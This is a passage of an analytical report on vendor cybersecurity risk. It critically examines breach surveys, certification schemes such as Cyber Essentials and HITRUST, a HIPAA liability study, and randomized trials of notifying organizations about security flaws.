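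Assessing a vendor also takes time, and the company may already be using the vendor while it waits. Of the respondents, 60% said that vendors typically take at least four months to answer a questionnaire, and on average 27% of vendors never answer. Once a vendor is in place, 45% of companies get updates on its security once a year or not at all. Most companies (58%) don't assess subcontractors.

### Why the headline rates cannot be compared

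Breach rates in these surveys range from about a third of companies to 90%. The oldest of the four below is the Ponemon Institute's *Data Risk in the Third-Party Ecosystem* (2018), which Opus, a seller of risk and compliance software, paid for.

| Survey | Seller behind it | Who answered | What counted | Period | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute, 2018 | Opus | 1,038 IT and security staff in the US and UK, all at companies with a vendor program | A data breach caused by a vendor that led to misuse of the company's sensitive data | Ever | 59% |
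| Same | Opus | Same | Same | 12 months | 42% |
| Prevalent, 2024, via Mitratech | Prevalent | Companies, most of them with a vendor program | A third-party data breach or other security incident | 12 months | 61% |
| KPMG, 2026 | KPMG | 851 managers and executives, 73% of them at companies with revenue above $5 billion | Monetary loss or reputational damage | 3 years | About 33% |
| ProcessUnity, 2026 | ProcessUnity | 1,465 people at companies with at least 500 employees | Data breaches or security incidents caused by vendors | 12 months | 86% |

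The Ponemon Institute's two 12-month figures measure different things, so they don't show that vendor breaches doubled between 2018 and 2026. The earlier question covered only misuse of the company's sensitive data, while the later one covered any security incident. The earlier survey was also limited to two countries and included companies with fewer than 500 employees. KPMG's figure is low partly because its respondents were reporting harm, and most incidents presumably do no serious damage. The figure also isn't limited to cybersecurity, so a bribery scandal at a supplier could count.

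The share of respondents who didn't know differs just as much. In 2018, 22% were unsure whether a vendor had caused a breach in the past year, and 29% were confident that a vendor would tell them about one. In 2026, 4% were unsure, even though respondents were asked for a number. Either companies have become better informed about their vendors or the later respondents were more willing to guess.

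Reported confidence also depends on how the question is worded. In 2018 the Ponemon Institute asked people to rate their vendor risk program from 1 to 10, and 35% gave it a 7 or higher. Among the same people, the share giving a 7 or higher was 38% for detecting vendor risks, 28% for minimizing them, and 16% for mitigating them. The gap between 28% and 16% is hard to explain except by the choice of verb. Wording could easily explain the rise from 35% in 2018 to 53% in 2026 too, since the later question was about assessments and not the whole program.

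Asking the same question each year avoids some of these problems. Among US respondents, the share reporting a vendor breach in the past 12 months rose from 34% in 2016 to 42% in 2017 and 45% in 2018. The 2018 US sample had around 600 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point rise. Prevalent's series is harder to believe. According to Mitratech, the 61% in 2024 was 49% higher than a year earlier and three times the 2021 level, which puts the 2021 figure at about 20%. If both series were right, the share of companies reporting a vendor breach would have fallen by more than half between 2018 and 2021 and then tripled by 2024. It seems more likely that the surveys reached different kinds of companies or that respondents understood the questions differently.

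Prevalent also found that use of security rating services had grown faster than use of any other tool, and suggested that breaches might be the reason. That would be reverse causation, with breaches prompting companies to do more vendor risk management, as when OpenAI expanded its vendor reviews after the Mixpanel breach.

### Surveys that compare outcomes by practice

KPMG's chart compares the quality of respondents' vendor data with their confidence in that same data. Among respondents with the best data, 52% were very confident, while 40% of those with inadequate data were not confident. KPMG presents this as evidence that confidence in a program depends on reliable data, but respondents were answering almost the same question twice. KPMG does not compare either answer with losses.

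The two older Ponemon studies also compare companies that had a vendor breach with those that didn't. The 2017 edition of *Data risk in the third-party ecosystem* reports that 46% of companies that evaluated vendors' security and privacy practices had a breach, against 66% of those that did not. Among companies with an inventory of the vendors that receive their data, 46% had a breach, against 65% of those without one. The report calls these the two most effective practices for reducing the likelihood of a breach.

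Those percentages must refer to breaches at any time in the past. Only 42% of all the companies reported one in the previous 12 months, and the rates for companies with and without a practice can't both be higher than the overall rate. So the study compares companies' current practices with breaches that may have happened years before those practices began.

In 2018, the Ponemon Institute instead compared the shares of breached and unbreached companies that had each practice. The last two columns below convert its results into breach rates, using the 12-month figures (42% breached, 36% not) and leaving out people who were unsure.

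| Practice or opinion | Breached companies | Unbreached companies | Breach rate with it | Breach rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequently reviews its vendor policies and programs | 17% | 65% | 23% | 73% |
| Gives vendor management sufficient resources | 15% | 60% | 23% | 71% |
| Considers vendors' safeguards sufficient to prevent a breach | 25% | 59% | 33% | 68% |
| Reports to the board on vendor risk | 25% | 53% | 35% | 65% |
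| Has an inventory of vendors that receive its data | 22% | 45% | 36% | 62% |
| Evaluates all vendors before hiring them | 31% | 50% | 42% | 62% |

The institute doesn't make clear whether it split the companies by breaches in the past year or at any time. If it used breaches at any time, the rates for evaluating vendors would be 53% and 72%, still a gap of about 20 points, as in 2017.

The results consistently favor vendor programs, but hindsight could produce the same pattern. The largest gaps, in the top rows, are for judgments such as whether reviews are frequent or resources sufficient. Someone whose company has just lost data through a vendor is likely to say no to both, even if its program is the same as that of a company that avoided a breach. The gaps are smaller for questions of fact, such as whether the company has an inventory.

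Company size could explain much of the remaining gap. A company with 30 vendors can list and evaluate all of them, and it has fewer vendors that could cause a breach. A company with 3,000 will probably fail to list and evaluate them all and have more breaches, whether or not evaluation prevents any. In the 2018 survey, 39% of the companies had 1,000 employees or fewer and 7% had more than 75,000, but the institute did not compare companies of similar size.

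Reverse causation and detection bias, by contrast, make controls look less useful than they are. Of the companies that had had a vendor breach, 53% changed their vendor risk program afterwards, presumably in most cases to strengthen it.

The size of the gap is a reason to doubt that evaluation caused all of it. If it did, and breaches occur independently, breach rates of 42% and 62% imply that evaluating vendors cut the expected number of breaches by over 40%. Yet most of these evaluations were light. Among companies that evaluated all their vendors, 62% did so by getting a signature on a contract with security obligations, 55% by asking for references and 53% by reading the vendor's policies. Only 39% required a security questionnaire, and 12% assessed the vendor's practices themselves. Signatures and references alone seem unlikely to have prevented that many breaches.

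## Studies that compare breach rates with and without vendor controls

A few studies compare the number of breaches or incidents with and without a particular requirement on vendors. The requirement is usually a security certificate, and in one study it is legal liability, so none of them tests a complete vendor risk program. In most cases the organization that published the result also runs, sells or promotes the control.

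### Cyber Essentials Plus at St. James's Place

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organization has five basic controls in place, including keeping software up to date and limiting who can use accounts. For the standard certificate, the organization assesses itself and a certification body checks its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same controls but adds testing by an outside auditor.

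St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, works through more than 2,800 independent advice firms, ranging from one-person offices to businesses with over 300 staff. It began requiring them to get the Cyber Essentials Plus certificate in 2023, according to Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials*. IASME, which runs the scheme for the government, published an interview with Matthew Smith, who heads cybersecurity at St. James's Place. He said that more than 1,600 of the firms went through certification in six months, and that security incidents among the partner firms had fallen by around 80% since 2023.

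The advice firms count as vendors here because they are outside businesses that handle client data. But St. James's Place has more power over them than most customers have over a vendor. The firms carry its brand, sell its products and use its IT systems, so they can't easily refuse its requirements.

Smith gave no incident counts, so the 80% fall could be due to chance. A fall from 100 incidents to 20 would be far too large for chance to explain, but a fall from 5 to 1 would not. Six incidents occurring at a constant rate would split at least that unevenly between two equal periods about 22% of the time. Smith also didn't define an incident. Most security incidents are not breaches, so breaches may have fallen by much more or much less than 80%.

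Besides requiring the certificate, St. James's Place toured its regional offices, ran webinars and training, and told partners about real attacks on firms like theirs. Some of the fall may be due to the training, so a company that copied only the certificate requirement might see a smaller fall.

St. James's Place could have run a better test while some 1,600 firms were getting certified, by comparing incidents at certified firms with incidents at firms that hadn't started. If 5% of uncertified firms have an incident in half a year and certification cuts that to 1%, about 280 firms in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Firms that certify early may be more careful, so the company would also have needed each group's incident record from the year before.

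Other users of the scheme report much less. The UK government commissioned Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which includes a survey of current and former certificate holders. Of 315 that use the scheme to manage risk from vendors, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they began, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say. Organizations that seldom had vendor incidents would not have noticed a fall, so these answers are weak evidence for or against the scheme. On the day the evaluation came out, Clark, the UK's cybersecurity minister, said in her speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that organizations that require third parties to hold the certificate were known to have fewer third-party incidents, though only 8% of these users could have confirmed that from experience.

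### Insurance claims by certified organizations

The government's other main figure comes from insurers. Certified organizations with annual turnover below £20 million can opt in to a cyber insurance policy with £25,000 of cover at no extra cost. Pye Tait Consulting cites a finding from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that certified organizations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organizations with the same policy and no certificate. By 2024 the figure was 92%, according to both Clark's speech and the annual review by NCSC (2024). Clark said the government could now prove the scheme works, but she did not give the number of policies or claims.

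The UK government said in a campaign this year that certified organizations make "92% fewer insurance claims". This must refer to the claim rate, because a comparison of total claims would be meaningless. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations held a certificate in February 2024. If all eligible organizations were equally likely to claim, the certified ones would make over 99% fewer claims in total because there are so few of them.

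Such a small minority is unlikely to be typical. In the evaluation, scheme users rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organizations that had never been certified. Scheme users also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer included as a case study, found in its first self-assessment that it already met around 90% of the requirements. Even so, the audit for the Plus certificate revealed faults that Marl then fixed.

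Selection would have to be strong to explain the whole gap. If the certificate had no effect, an 80% gap would mean that the organizations that sought it were already filing claims at a fifth of the others' rate, and a 92% gap would mean about a twelfth. If they started at half the others' rate, an 80% gap would mean that certification cut their claims by 60%.

The insurance also adds a selection effect. Certified organizations get the policy free, while uncertified holders of the same policy presumably bought it, and companies that expect incidents are more likely to buy insurance. Some certified organizations told Pye Tait Consulting's interviewers that they already had larger policies. They would probably claim on those instead, so their incidents would be missing from the comparison.

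The controls probably still have some real effect. Pye Tait Consulting also cites a 2015 technical evaluation by Such and colleagues, in which the five controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, and none were mitigated without them. But all of this evidence concerns the vendor's chance of being compromised, not whether a compromise would reach the customer. It also covers only small vendors, because the policy excludes larger ones.

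### Health vendors made liable in 2013

The best-known academic study is of a change in US law. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) long applied to hospitals, doctors and insurers but not directly to the vendors that handled patient data for them. In January 2013 the government published the Omnibus Rule, which made those vendors directly liable and gave them until September 23 to comply. Penalties under HIPAA can reach $1.5 million. The rule relies on the same incentive as the liability clauses in vendor contracts, though it is not a vendor risk program.

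*Profiles in patient privacy protection* (Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) uses the government's public list of health data breaches that affected more than 500 people. The list had 1,819 entries between October 2009 and January 2017, and Yaraghi and Gopal attributed 279 of them to vendors. The comparison group was hospitals, insurers and other organizations that HIPAA already covered.

Vendor breaches fell from 3.57 a month before the rule to 2.84 after it, while breaches in the comparison group rose from 13.27 to 22.57. Yaraghi and Gopal subtracted one change from the other and got a reduction of 10.03 breaches a month, which was highly statistically significant. They also projected the earlier gap between the groups forward and estimated that the rule had prevented 165 breaches. The journal version (Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018), with data to August 2017, raised the estimate to 180.

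Almost all of the 10.03 comes from the rise in the comparison group. The vendors' decline of 0.73 a month was not statistically significant. Subtracting raw counts also makes little sense when one group is almost four times as large as the other, because it assumes that vendor breaches would have risen by 9.30 a month from a base of 3.57. If they had risen by the same percentage as the others, 70%, they would have reached 6.1 a month. The actual figure of 2.84 is about half that, which would still be a large effect.

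The estimate of 165 prevented breaches is hard to believe for a similar reason. At the old rate, vendors would have had about 143 breaches in the 40 months after the deadline, so the rule could have prevented 165 only if vendor breaches had been about to double. Yaraghi and Gopal assumed that, without the rule, vendor breaches would have followed the comparison group's trend. But they also report that before the rule, vendor breaches were roughly constant while the comparison group's were rising.

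The way Yaraghi and Gopal sorted the breaches may be a bigger problem. They appear to have counted a breach as a vendor breach only if the vendor reported it, but when a vendor loses a hospital's data, the hospital may file the report instead. *Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (Ignatovski, 2026) also counts breaches that hospitals and insurers reported but marked as involving a vendor. Its yearly figures through 2016 add up to 1,823 breaches, nearly the same total as Yaraghi and Gopal's, but it counts 395 vendor breaches where they counted 279. Their comparison group therefore probably contained more than a hundred vendor breaches.

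The table compares the two ways of counting. The second row is calculated from Ignatovski's yearly figures, with 2010 to 2013 as the period before the rule and 2014 to 2016 as the period after.

| What counts as a vendor breach | Vendor breaches per month, before and after | Change | Other breaches per month, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor filed the report | 3.57 and 2.84 | −20% | 13.27 and 22.57 | +70% |
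| The report names a vendor as involved | 4.1 and 5.4 | +31% | 14.5 and 19.9 | +38% |

With the wider count, vendor breaches grew almost as fast as other breaches, and the apparent effect of the rule nearly disappears. Much of the fall that Yaraghi and Gopal found may therefore reflect a change in who filed the reports. The wider count is also imperfect because, as Ignatovski points out, the rule changed who had to report and how vendor involvement was recorded. If hospitals became more careful about naming vendors after 2013, a real improvement would not show up in the wider count.

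The design requires that the rule did not affect the comparison group, but it may have. *Patient Health Record Protection Beyond the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* (Subramanian, Sengupta and Xu, 2024) lists a new standard for which events count as reportable breaches among the rule's changes. This change could raise the number of reports from hospitals without any change in their security. Reports from the comparison group did jump around the compliance deadline.

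Subramanian and colleagues ran their own before-and-after test, comparing states whose privacy laws are stricter than HIPAA with states that rely on HIPAA alone, and found no significant effect (P = 0.50). But the federal rule took effect in both groups at once, and they measured the number of people affected by all breaches, so their result provides little evidence about vendors.

Ignatovski's main finding is that vendors were involved in 22.1% of breaches before the rule, 20.9% from 2014 to 2019 and 36.6% from 2020 to 2025. Shares have the defects described earlier, but the number of vendor-involved breaches also rose, from 119 in 2019 to 264 in 2020. That was seven years after the rule, so liability did not keep vendor breaches low for long. Ignatovski concludes that the rule produced no detectable reduction, but he can't exclude the possibility that breaches would have risen faster without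 it. He suggests that direct enforcement against vendors has been too limited to deter them.

### HITRUST's breach-free environments

HITRUST, a US company, certifies organizations that meet a detailed list of security requirements. Outside assessors check each organization, and HITRUST reviews their work. According to HITRUST's *The Cybersecurity Trust Crisis* (2026), a press release for its annual report, 99.62% of certified environments reported no security breach in 2025. The company contrasts this with unnamed surveys in which more than 40% of organizations reported a breach.

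The two figures measure different things, so the roughly hundredfold difference between them does not show that certified environments are breached that much less often. An environment is the set of systems that a certificate covers, which may be a small part of a company. A hospital chain could certify its patient records platform and then lose data through an email system outside the certificate. The chain would count as breached in a survey but not in HITRUST's figure. Survey rates also vary widely with the wording of the question, as the vendor surveys showed.

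The people reporting also differ. Survey respondents usually answer anonymously, while a certified company reports a breach to the organization that issued its certificate and may worry about losing the certificate. HITRUST's headline describes the environments as "breach-free", but that group would include any environment whose breach went unnoticed or unreported. With 1,000 environments, 99.62% would mean about four reported breaches, so four more unreported ones would double the breach rate.

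A fairer comparison would use similar systems without a certificate. If 2% of those systems had a reportable breach each year (an invented figure), HITRUST's 0.38% would be about a fifth of their rate. Some of that gap would be a selection effect. HITRUST could help readers estimate how much by publishing breach rates for the same environments in the years before certification, or for applicants that failed.

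How much this selection effect matters depends on whether the customer is choosing a vendor or requiring existing vendors to get certified. If certified vendors are breached less often, a company choosing between two payroll processors can benefit from picking the certified one, whether or not certification made it safer. A company that forces its existing vendors to get certified benefits only if certification itself reduces breaches, because those vendors didn't choose it. The gaps that HITRUST and the UK insurers report may therefore be useful for choosing vendors even if they greatly overstate the effect of requiring certification.

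Security measurements taken from outside a company could help customers avoid badly run vendors in the same way. *Risky Business* (2019) linked weaknesses that outsiders can measure to botnet infections, in which criminals secretly control an organization's computers, though the strength of the link differed by type of organization. The researchers did not test whether customers that use such measurements to choose vendors have fewer vendor-caused breaches.

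### VivoSecurity's count of vendors and certified staff

VivoSecurity sells statistical models that estimate a company's chance of a data breach. Its chief executive, Thomas Lee, presented two results at a 2025 conference held by ISC2, which issues the CISSP, a certification for security professionals. He reported that the best predictor of a lower chance of a breach is the number of staff with a CISSP or a CISA, a similar certification for auditors. He also reported that a large company's risk from vendors depends mainly on the number of vendors that hold its data (N), according to the formula 0.07 × N.

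The formula's result passes 100% at 15 vendors, so it can't be the probability ISC2 says it is. ISC2 also doesn't give a time period or say how large a breach has to be to count. The table shows two readings that would make sense of the formula.

| Reading of 0.07 × N | 15 vendors | 100 vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 105% (impossible) | 700% (impossible) |
| Expected number of breaches | 1.05, or a 65% chance of at least one | 7 |
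| Probability in percent (0.07% per vendor) | 1.05% | 7% |

The formula is most naturally read as giving the expected number of breaches, which matches the model used earlier. Each vendor would then have a 7% chance of causing a breach. If that were a yearly chance, a company with 100 such vendors would average seven breaches a year, which seems too many if these are the large breaches that Lee discusses. This reading is more plausible if the formula covers several years or includes small breaches.

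*Aggregated vendor risk*, an earlier article by Yang, Zelinger and colleagues, including Lee, gives some support to the percentage reading. According to the article, a perfect model would find half of all breaches of personal data in 0.04% of companies. That implies that about 0.08% of companies have such a breach in whatever period the article covers, which is close to 0.07%. But that figure covers all companies, and vendors that hold data for large customers are probably at higher risk. The meaning of the formula remains unclear, and the two readings differ by a factor of 100.

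The article also has an arithmetic error. Yang and colleagues consider 50 vendors that each have a 1.6% chance of a breach per year and conclude that a breach will occur about once every 5 months. The expected number is 50 × 0.016 = 0.8 a year, or one every 15 months. Their main point still holds, because a risk that looks negligible for each vendor adds up to a 55% chance of at least one breach a year across the 50 vendors.

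The model seems to rank companies well. Yang and colleagues report that it can identify 0.4% of companies that account for half of all breaches of personal data, so those companies are breached about 125 times as often as the average. But their figures imply that only about one in ten of those companies would have a breach in the period.

Good prediction doesn't show that certified staff prevent breaches. A company that employs many of them probably also has a bigger security budget and managers who care about security, and any of these could be the reason it has fewer breaches. Lee tells customers to ask vendors how many certified staff they have. If many customers did, vendors could pay for more employees to take the exams without otherwise improving their security, and the number would predict breaches less accurately. ISC2 earns money from the CISSP, so it has an interest in the result.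 Its article quotes Lee telling holders that their value has been "objectively measured".

In *A New People-Centric Approach to Determining an Organization's Exposure* (SecTor, 2024), the abstract of a conference talk on the same approach, Lee and his colleagues also promise to explain why questionnaires, auditors' reports and risk scores do not manage the cumulative risk from vendors. The regression can't establish that, because it leaves out security controls and so can't show whether checking them helps. Yang and colleagues explain that they built their models from other factors because nobody can collect information about controls from all the companies that have and have not been breached.

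Reducing the number of vendors that hold data is sensible for other reasons, and Chen and Anwar also recommend it. They propose that researchers measure a company's exposure, for example by the number of vendors that hold identifiable customer data, and test whether it predicts how fast the company notifies people, what the cleanup costs and how much customers lose. Testing whether exposure predicts the number of breaches would be just as useful, and could provide an independent check of VivoSecurity's formula.

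### Why one firm cannot learn from its own record

Without good published comparisons, a firm might hope to judge its program by its own breaches. One clean year reveals almost nothing, as the earlier example showed, and even a long record helps little. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of a vendor-caused breach each year and a program cuts it to 8%. The standard formula gives the number of firms a study needs in each group to detect the difference with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success:

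n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92] ÷ (0.10 − 0.08)²

n = 7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

The value 1.96 comes from the confidence level, and 0.84 comes from the chance of detecting a real difference. The bracket measures how much results vary by chance within the two groups, and the last term is the square of the difference to be detected. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of firms needed.

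| Yearly risk without the program | Yearly risk with it | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 2% | 130 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |

A single firm comparing its own breach rates before and after the program would need about 3,200 years of records from each period. Ten years without a breach are only weak evidence that the program works, because the chance of such a run is 35% if the program does nothing and 43% if it cuts the annual risk to 8%. An executive who initially thought the program equally likely to work or not should raise the probability that it works to only about 55% after those ten years.

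A program's effect is even harder to detect when a study counts all breaches. If half of a firm's breaches come through vendors, a program that prevents a fifth of those reduces the total by a tenth. Detecting a fall in the breach rate from 10% to 9% takes about 13,500 firms in each group.

A large customer has more events to compare if it counts compromises at its vendors instead of breaches of its own data. The average company in ProcessUnity's survey had 2,643 vendors and assessed 36% of them. If 10% of unassessed vendors are compromised in a year, that company could detect a drop to about 7% among the assessed ones within one year. But it would have to choose at random which vendors to assess and learn of compromises equally often in both groups. Real programs concentrate on the riskiest vendors, so they meet neither condition.

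Large claims are easier to test than modest ones because they require smaller samples. If requiring a certificate cut vendor breaches by 80%, an insurer or regulator could confirm it with a few hundred firms. A program that prevents a fifth of vendor breaches might well be worth its cost, but confirming the effect would take thousands of firms that record breaches in the same way. Researchers can use smaller samples if they measure something more common than a breach, such as whether a vendor fixes a weakness after a customer points it out.

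## Whether vendors fix the weaknesses they are told about

Companies often hire or keep vendors despite the weaknesses they find, so the benefit of assessing vendors depends mostly on whether the vendors fix those weaknesses.

### How long weaknesses stay open

For its 2026 report, Verizon tracked how quickly vendors fixed weaknesses in their cloud accounts. Only 23% of vendors completely fixed missing or badly set up multifactor authentication, although vendors closed half of all such findings within a month. They took almost eight months to close half of the findings on weak passwords and badly set permissions.

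A vendor can fix most of its findings and still not be among the 23%. If a vendor has five accounts without multifactor authentication and a 75% chance of fixing each one, it has only a 24% chance of fixing all five, and an attacker may need only one unprotected account. Delay also raises the risk. If attackers have the same small chance each month of exploiting an open weakness, one that stays open for eight months is about eight times as likely to be exploited as one fixed after a month.

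Verizon doesn't say in its summary whether anyone had told these vendors about the weaknesses, so the figures may be weak evidence of how vendors respond to customers. Customers do no better. The typical organization took 43 days to fully patch a critical software flaw, up from 32 days a year earlier. Some customers probably don't meet the standard they demand of their vendors.

### Vendors hired before the repairs

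A customer has the most influence before it signs the contract, but the companies in ProcessUnity's survey often don't use it. Before a vendor starts work, only 16% of companies complete at least 90% of the fixes they want, and 18% complete none. Another 22% complete up to a quarter of the fixes, 22% complete between a quarter and half, and 22% complete between half and 90%. Using the midpoint of each range, we estimate that the average company completes about 42%.

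Among surveyed companies that finish half or less, 66% cited a lack of resources as a reason they don't do more, and 46% said the business needed the vendor immediately. ProcessUnity points out that once the contract is signed, a customer has little power to make a vendor fix anything. About a fifth of companies don't track whether the fixes get done.

Many assessments never produce a list of fixes because 27% of vendors never answer. Among companies with more than 10,000 employees, 64% say an assessment takes more than four months to complete. Of all the companies surveyed, 40% have a backlog of assessments. The common causes are a shortage of money, tools or expertise (67%), vendors that don't respond (64%) and incomplete answers (62%).

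In the earlier example, assessing 80 of 200 vendors cut those 80 vendors' chance of compromise by a quarter and lowered the firm's expected breaches from 1.0 to 0.9 a year. Suppose a firm gets that full reduction only when every assessed vendor answers and makes every repair. If only 73% answer and they make only 42% of the repairs, the reduction shrinks to about 8%, and the firm still expects 0.97 breaches a year. Repairs made after the contract starts would lower that number, but the survey did not count them.

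### Warning owners about specific flaws

Researchers need an experiment, not a survey, to find out whether vendors fix weaknesses because customers ask. They have to tell some organizations about a weakness, leave others alone and compare the two groups. Several teams have done this, but with organizations on the internet that they had no relationship with, instead of vendors.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, scanned the internet for three kinds of weakness: industrial control systems that anyone could connect to, firewalls that were looser on the newer internet addressing system (IPv6) than on the older one, and badly configured servers that attackers were using to flood other sites with traffic. They found about 310,000 vulnerable machines, run by networks with about 12,000 listed contacts. Li's doctoral dissertation, *Remedying Security Concerns at an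 Internet Scale* (2019), describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers randomly assigned these contacts to groups. Some got a short email, some a short email with a link to instructions, and some a detailed email. For other groups, the researchers sent the information to national computer emergency teams, which were supposed to pass it on. A control group got nothing. The firewall test had no true control group because the researchers felt obliged to notify everyone before a related paper came out, so they used the same machines' record over the preceding 25 days for comparison. They then scanned the machines daily to see which were still vulnerable.

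Detailed emails sent directly to the network's contact worked best. For firewalls, the share of contacts that had acted after two weeks was 2.4 times as high as in the comparison group, and for control systems it was three times as high. But the best approach got only about 11 more contacts in every hundred to act, and no more than 18% acted in any group, even though Li counts a contact as having acted if it fixed even one machine. A second email made no difference. For the servers used in floods, none of the messages had a significant effect, perhaps because the owners had ignored earlier warnings.

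In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran a similar trial on 44,790 websites in early 2016. Most of the sites used old versions of WordPress, a program for running websites, with known flaws that an update would fix. Another 925 were popular sites with flaws of their own, probably unknown to the owners, that let attackers run code in visitors' browsers. The researchers split the sites at random into five equal groups and sent two reminders to those they notified. The table shows the share of sites no longer vulnerable after about a month.

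| Who got the notice | WordPress sites | Sites with their own flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 23.3% | 2.2% |
| Standard addresses at the site, such as webmaster@ | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| The domain's registered owner | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| The site's hosting provider | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| National and global security coordinators | 25.9% | 16.8% |

Notifying WordPress site owners of flaws did little because many were going to update anyway. Notices mattered much more when the owner had no other way to learn of the flaw. This is more encouraging for customers who test a vendor's systems themselves than for those who only remind vendors to install updates.

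The second column slightly overstates the effect. Nine of the notified sites had the same flaw in a script written by an outside supplier, and all nine became safe on the day it was fixed. By chance, none of the control sites used that script. Without those nine, about 11% of the notified sites fixed their flaw, which is still five times the control rate. As with these nine sites, a vendor may be unable to repair a weakness itself if it comes from one of its own suppliers.

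### Publishing the results

In both of those trials, organizations lost nothing by ignoring the email. He, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation*, tested whether publicity would help. They used spam as a sign of poor security because criminals send most of it from infected computers they control without the owners' knowledge.

Researchers randomly divided 7,919 US organizations into three groups, matched by characteristics such as industry and size. The first group got nothing. Each organization in the second group got private emails in early 2014 reporting how much spam it sent, which of its internet addresses sent it, and how it ranked in its industry. Organizations in the third group got the same report and a warning that anyone could look up their results on a public website. The researchers then compared spam in the six months before and after the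 experiment began.

On average, neither private nor public reports had a significant effect on how much spam organizations sent. The public report reduced spam only among the quarter of organizations that had sent the most, and the private report didn't help even the worst spammers. *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016), the published article, reports the same pattern.

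The size of the effect is unclear. In the 2015 draft, large spammers in the public group sent about 70% less spam than those in the control group. *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, Brooks's article for the researchers' university, puts the reduction at a third. The result may also be due to chance. He and colleagues tested two kinds of report in four size groups, and if neither kind had any effect, at least one of the eight comparisons would still look significant about a third of the time. But they had predicted that large spammers would respond most to publicity, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

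Few outsiders seem to have looked at the rankings. The website had 2,370 visitors, and most came through direct links, which the researchers took to be the links in their own emails. If so, the possibility of customers looking was enough to get the worst organizations to act.

*Do Reputational Sanctions Deter Negligence in Information Security Management* reports a similar pattern from publicity, though the study was not randomized. After researchers began listing the ten organizations that sent the most spam in each of four countries, organizations in those countries cut their spam more than organizations in similar countries did, and the listed ones cut it most. Part of the listed organizations' larger drop could be chance, because organizations that make a top-ten list in an unusually bad month will often improve anyway.

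*Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* reports mixed results from a later randomized trial in Asia. The researchers told 631 of 1,262 firms how their security compared with that of their peers. Spam fell significantly according to one of two data sources. The number of fraudulent websites on the firms' servers did not fall overall, though it did among firms that weren't web hosts.

### A customer with a contract to withhold

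A customer has some advantages over these researchers. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, say that large notification campaigns have had trouble reaching the right person and giving them a reason to act. A customer usually knows whom to call at its vendor, and it can refuse to sign or renew a contract.

The website trial had a small effect largely because only 5.8% of the reports got through. Owners who read a report fixed the problem about 40% of the time, which implies fixes at 2.3% of sites, close to the actual gain of about 2.5 percentage points for WordPress sites. A customer that reached every vendor could do much better, although owners who read emails from strangers may be more careful than most. Customers do get through more often than the trial did. ProcessUnity's respondents hear back from 73% of their vendors.

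Consequences also seem to make people more likely to fix a problem. Li studied 760,935 cases in which Google found that someone had hijacked a website. When Google only put a warning in its search results, 43.4% of the sites got cleaned up. That rose to 54.6% when it also showed a warning in visitors' browsers and emailed the site, and to over 75% when it could message the owner directly. The sites weren't assigned at random, so differences between the sites may partly explain these results. But the owners had a strong reason to act because the warnings drove visitors away, and Google checked the site again before removing them.

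Even so, over 12% of the cleaned-up sites were hijacked again within 30 days. Some owners had probably removed the visible damage without fixing the weakness that let the attackers in. A vendor could do the same by fixing only the account that an auditor noticed.

A customer's request could also be less effective than the researchers' emails. The researchers told each owner which machine or page was vulnerable and then checked whether it had been fixed. A customer working from a questionnaire may have only the vendor's word for both the problem and the repair. The customer may also be asking for something harder than changing a firewall setting, such as redesigning who can see what, which could be why permission problems stay open so long.

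A customer's threat to leave also has to be believable, and it rarely is when a small client depends on a large vendor. *Make notifications great again* tested a form of customer pressure on the operators of badly configured nameservers, the computers that translate web addresses into numbers. Telling the operators' customers about the problem, so that they could complain, led to slightly fewer repairs than telling the operators directly. In the website trial, notifying hosting providers didn't produce more repairs than notifying site owners, even though providers could have taken vulnerable sites offline and a few threatened to.

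The trials therefore don't settle how much a customer can get a vendor to fix. A large customer could plausibly do much better than the researchers did if it finds a specific flaw before signing the contract and checks the repair, while a small customer that sends a long questionnaire to a vendor it already depends on could do worse.

A large company could test whether more vendors fix their weaknesses when contract renewal depends on it. It would tell all its vendors about their weaknesses but randomly choose which contracts require a verified repair by a set date for renewal. If 23% of vendors normally fix everything, as in Verizon's data on multifactor authentication, the company would need about 310 vendors in each group to detect a rise to 33%. The average company in ProcessUnity's survey assesses about 950 vendors, which is enough for both groups.

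### Breaches as the outcome

These trials counted repaired machines, repaired websites, spam or fraudulent pages, but none counted breaches. A brief search found no randomized trial that did. The paper on the Asian trial lists linking its spam and phishing data to the chance of a data breach as future work.

Repairs probably prevent some breaches. Li cites earlier research in which organizations that patched promptly had fewer security incidents, but calls such evidence rare. The finding is also only a correlation.

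Because notices increase repairs only modestly, their effect on breaches is also hard to detect. In the best case from Li's trial, notices raised the share of contacts that acted from about 7% to 18%, so the share that did nothing fell from 93% to 82%, a relative drop of about 12%. If all of a vendor's risk came from that one weakness and any repair removed it completely, notices would cut breaches by about 12%, for example from 10% of vendors a year to 8.8%. To detect that difference, a trial would need roughly 9,300 vendors in each group and a reliable count of their breaches.

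## The argument that programs produce paperwork instead of security

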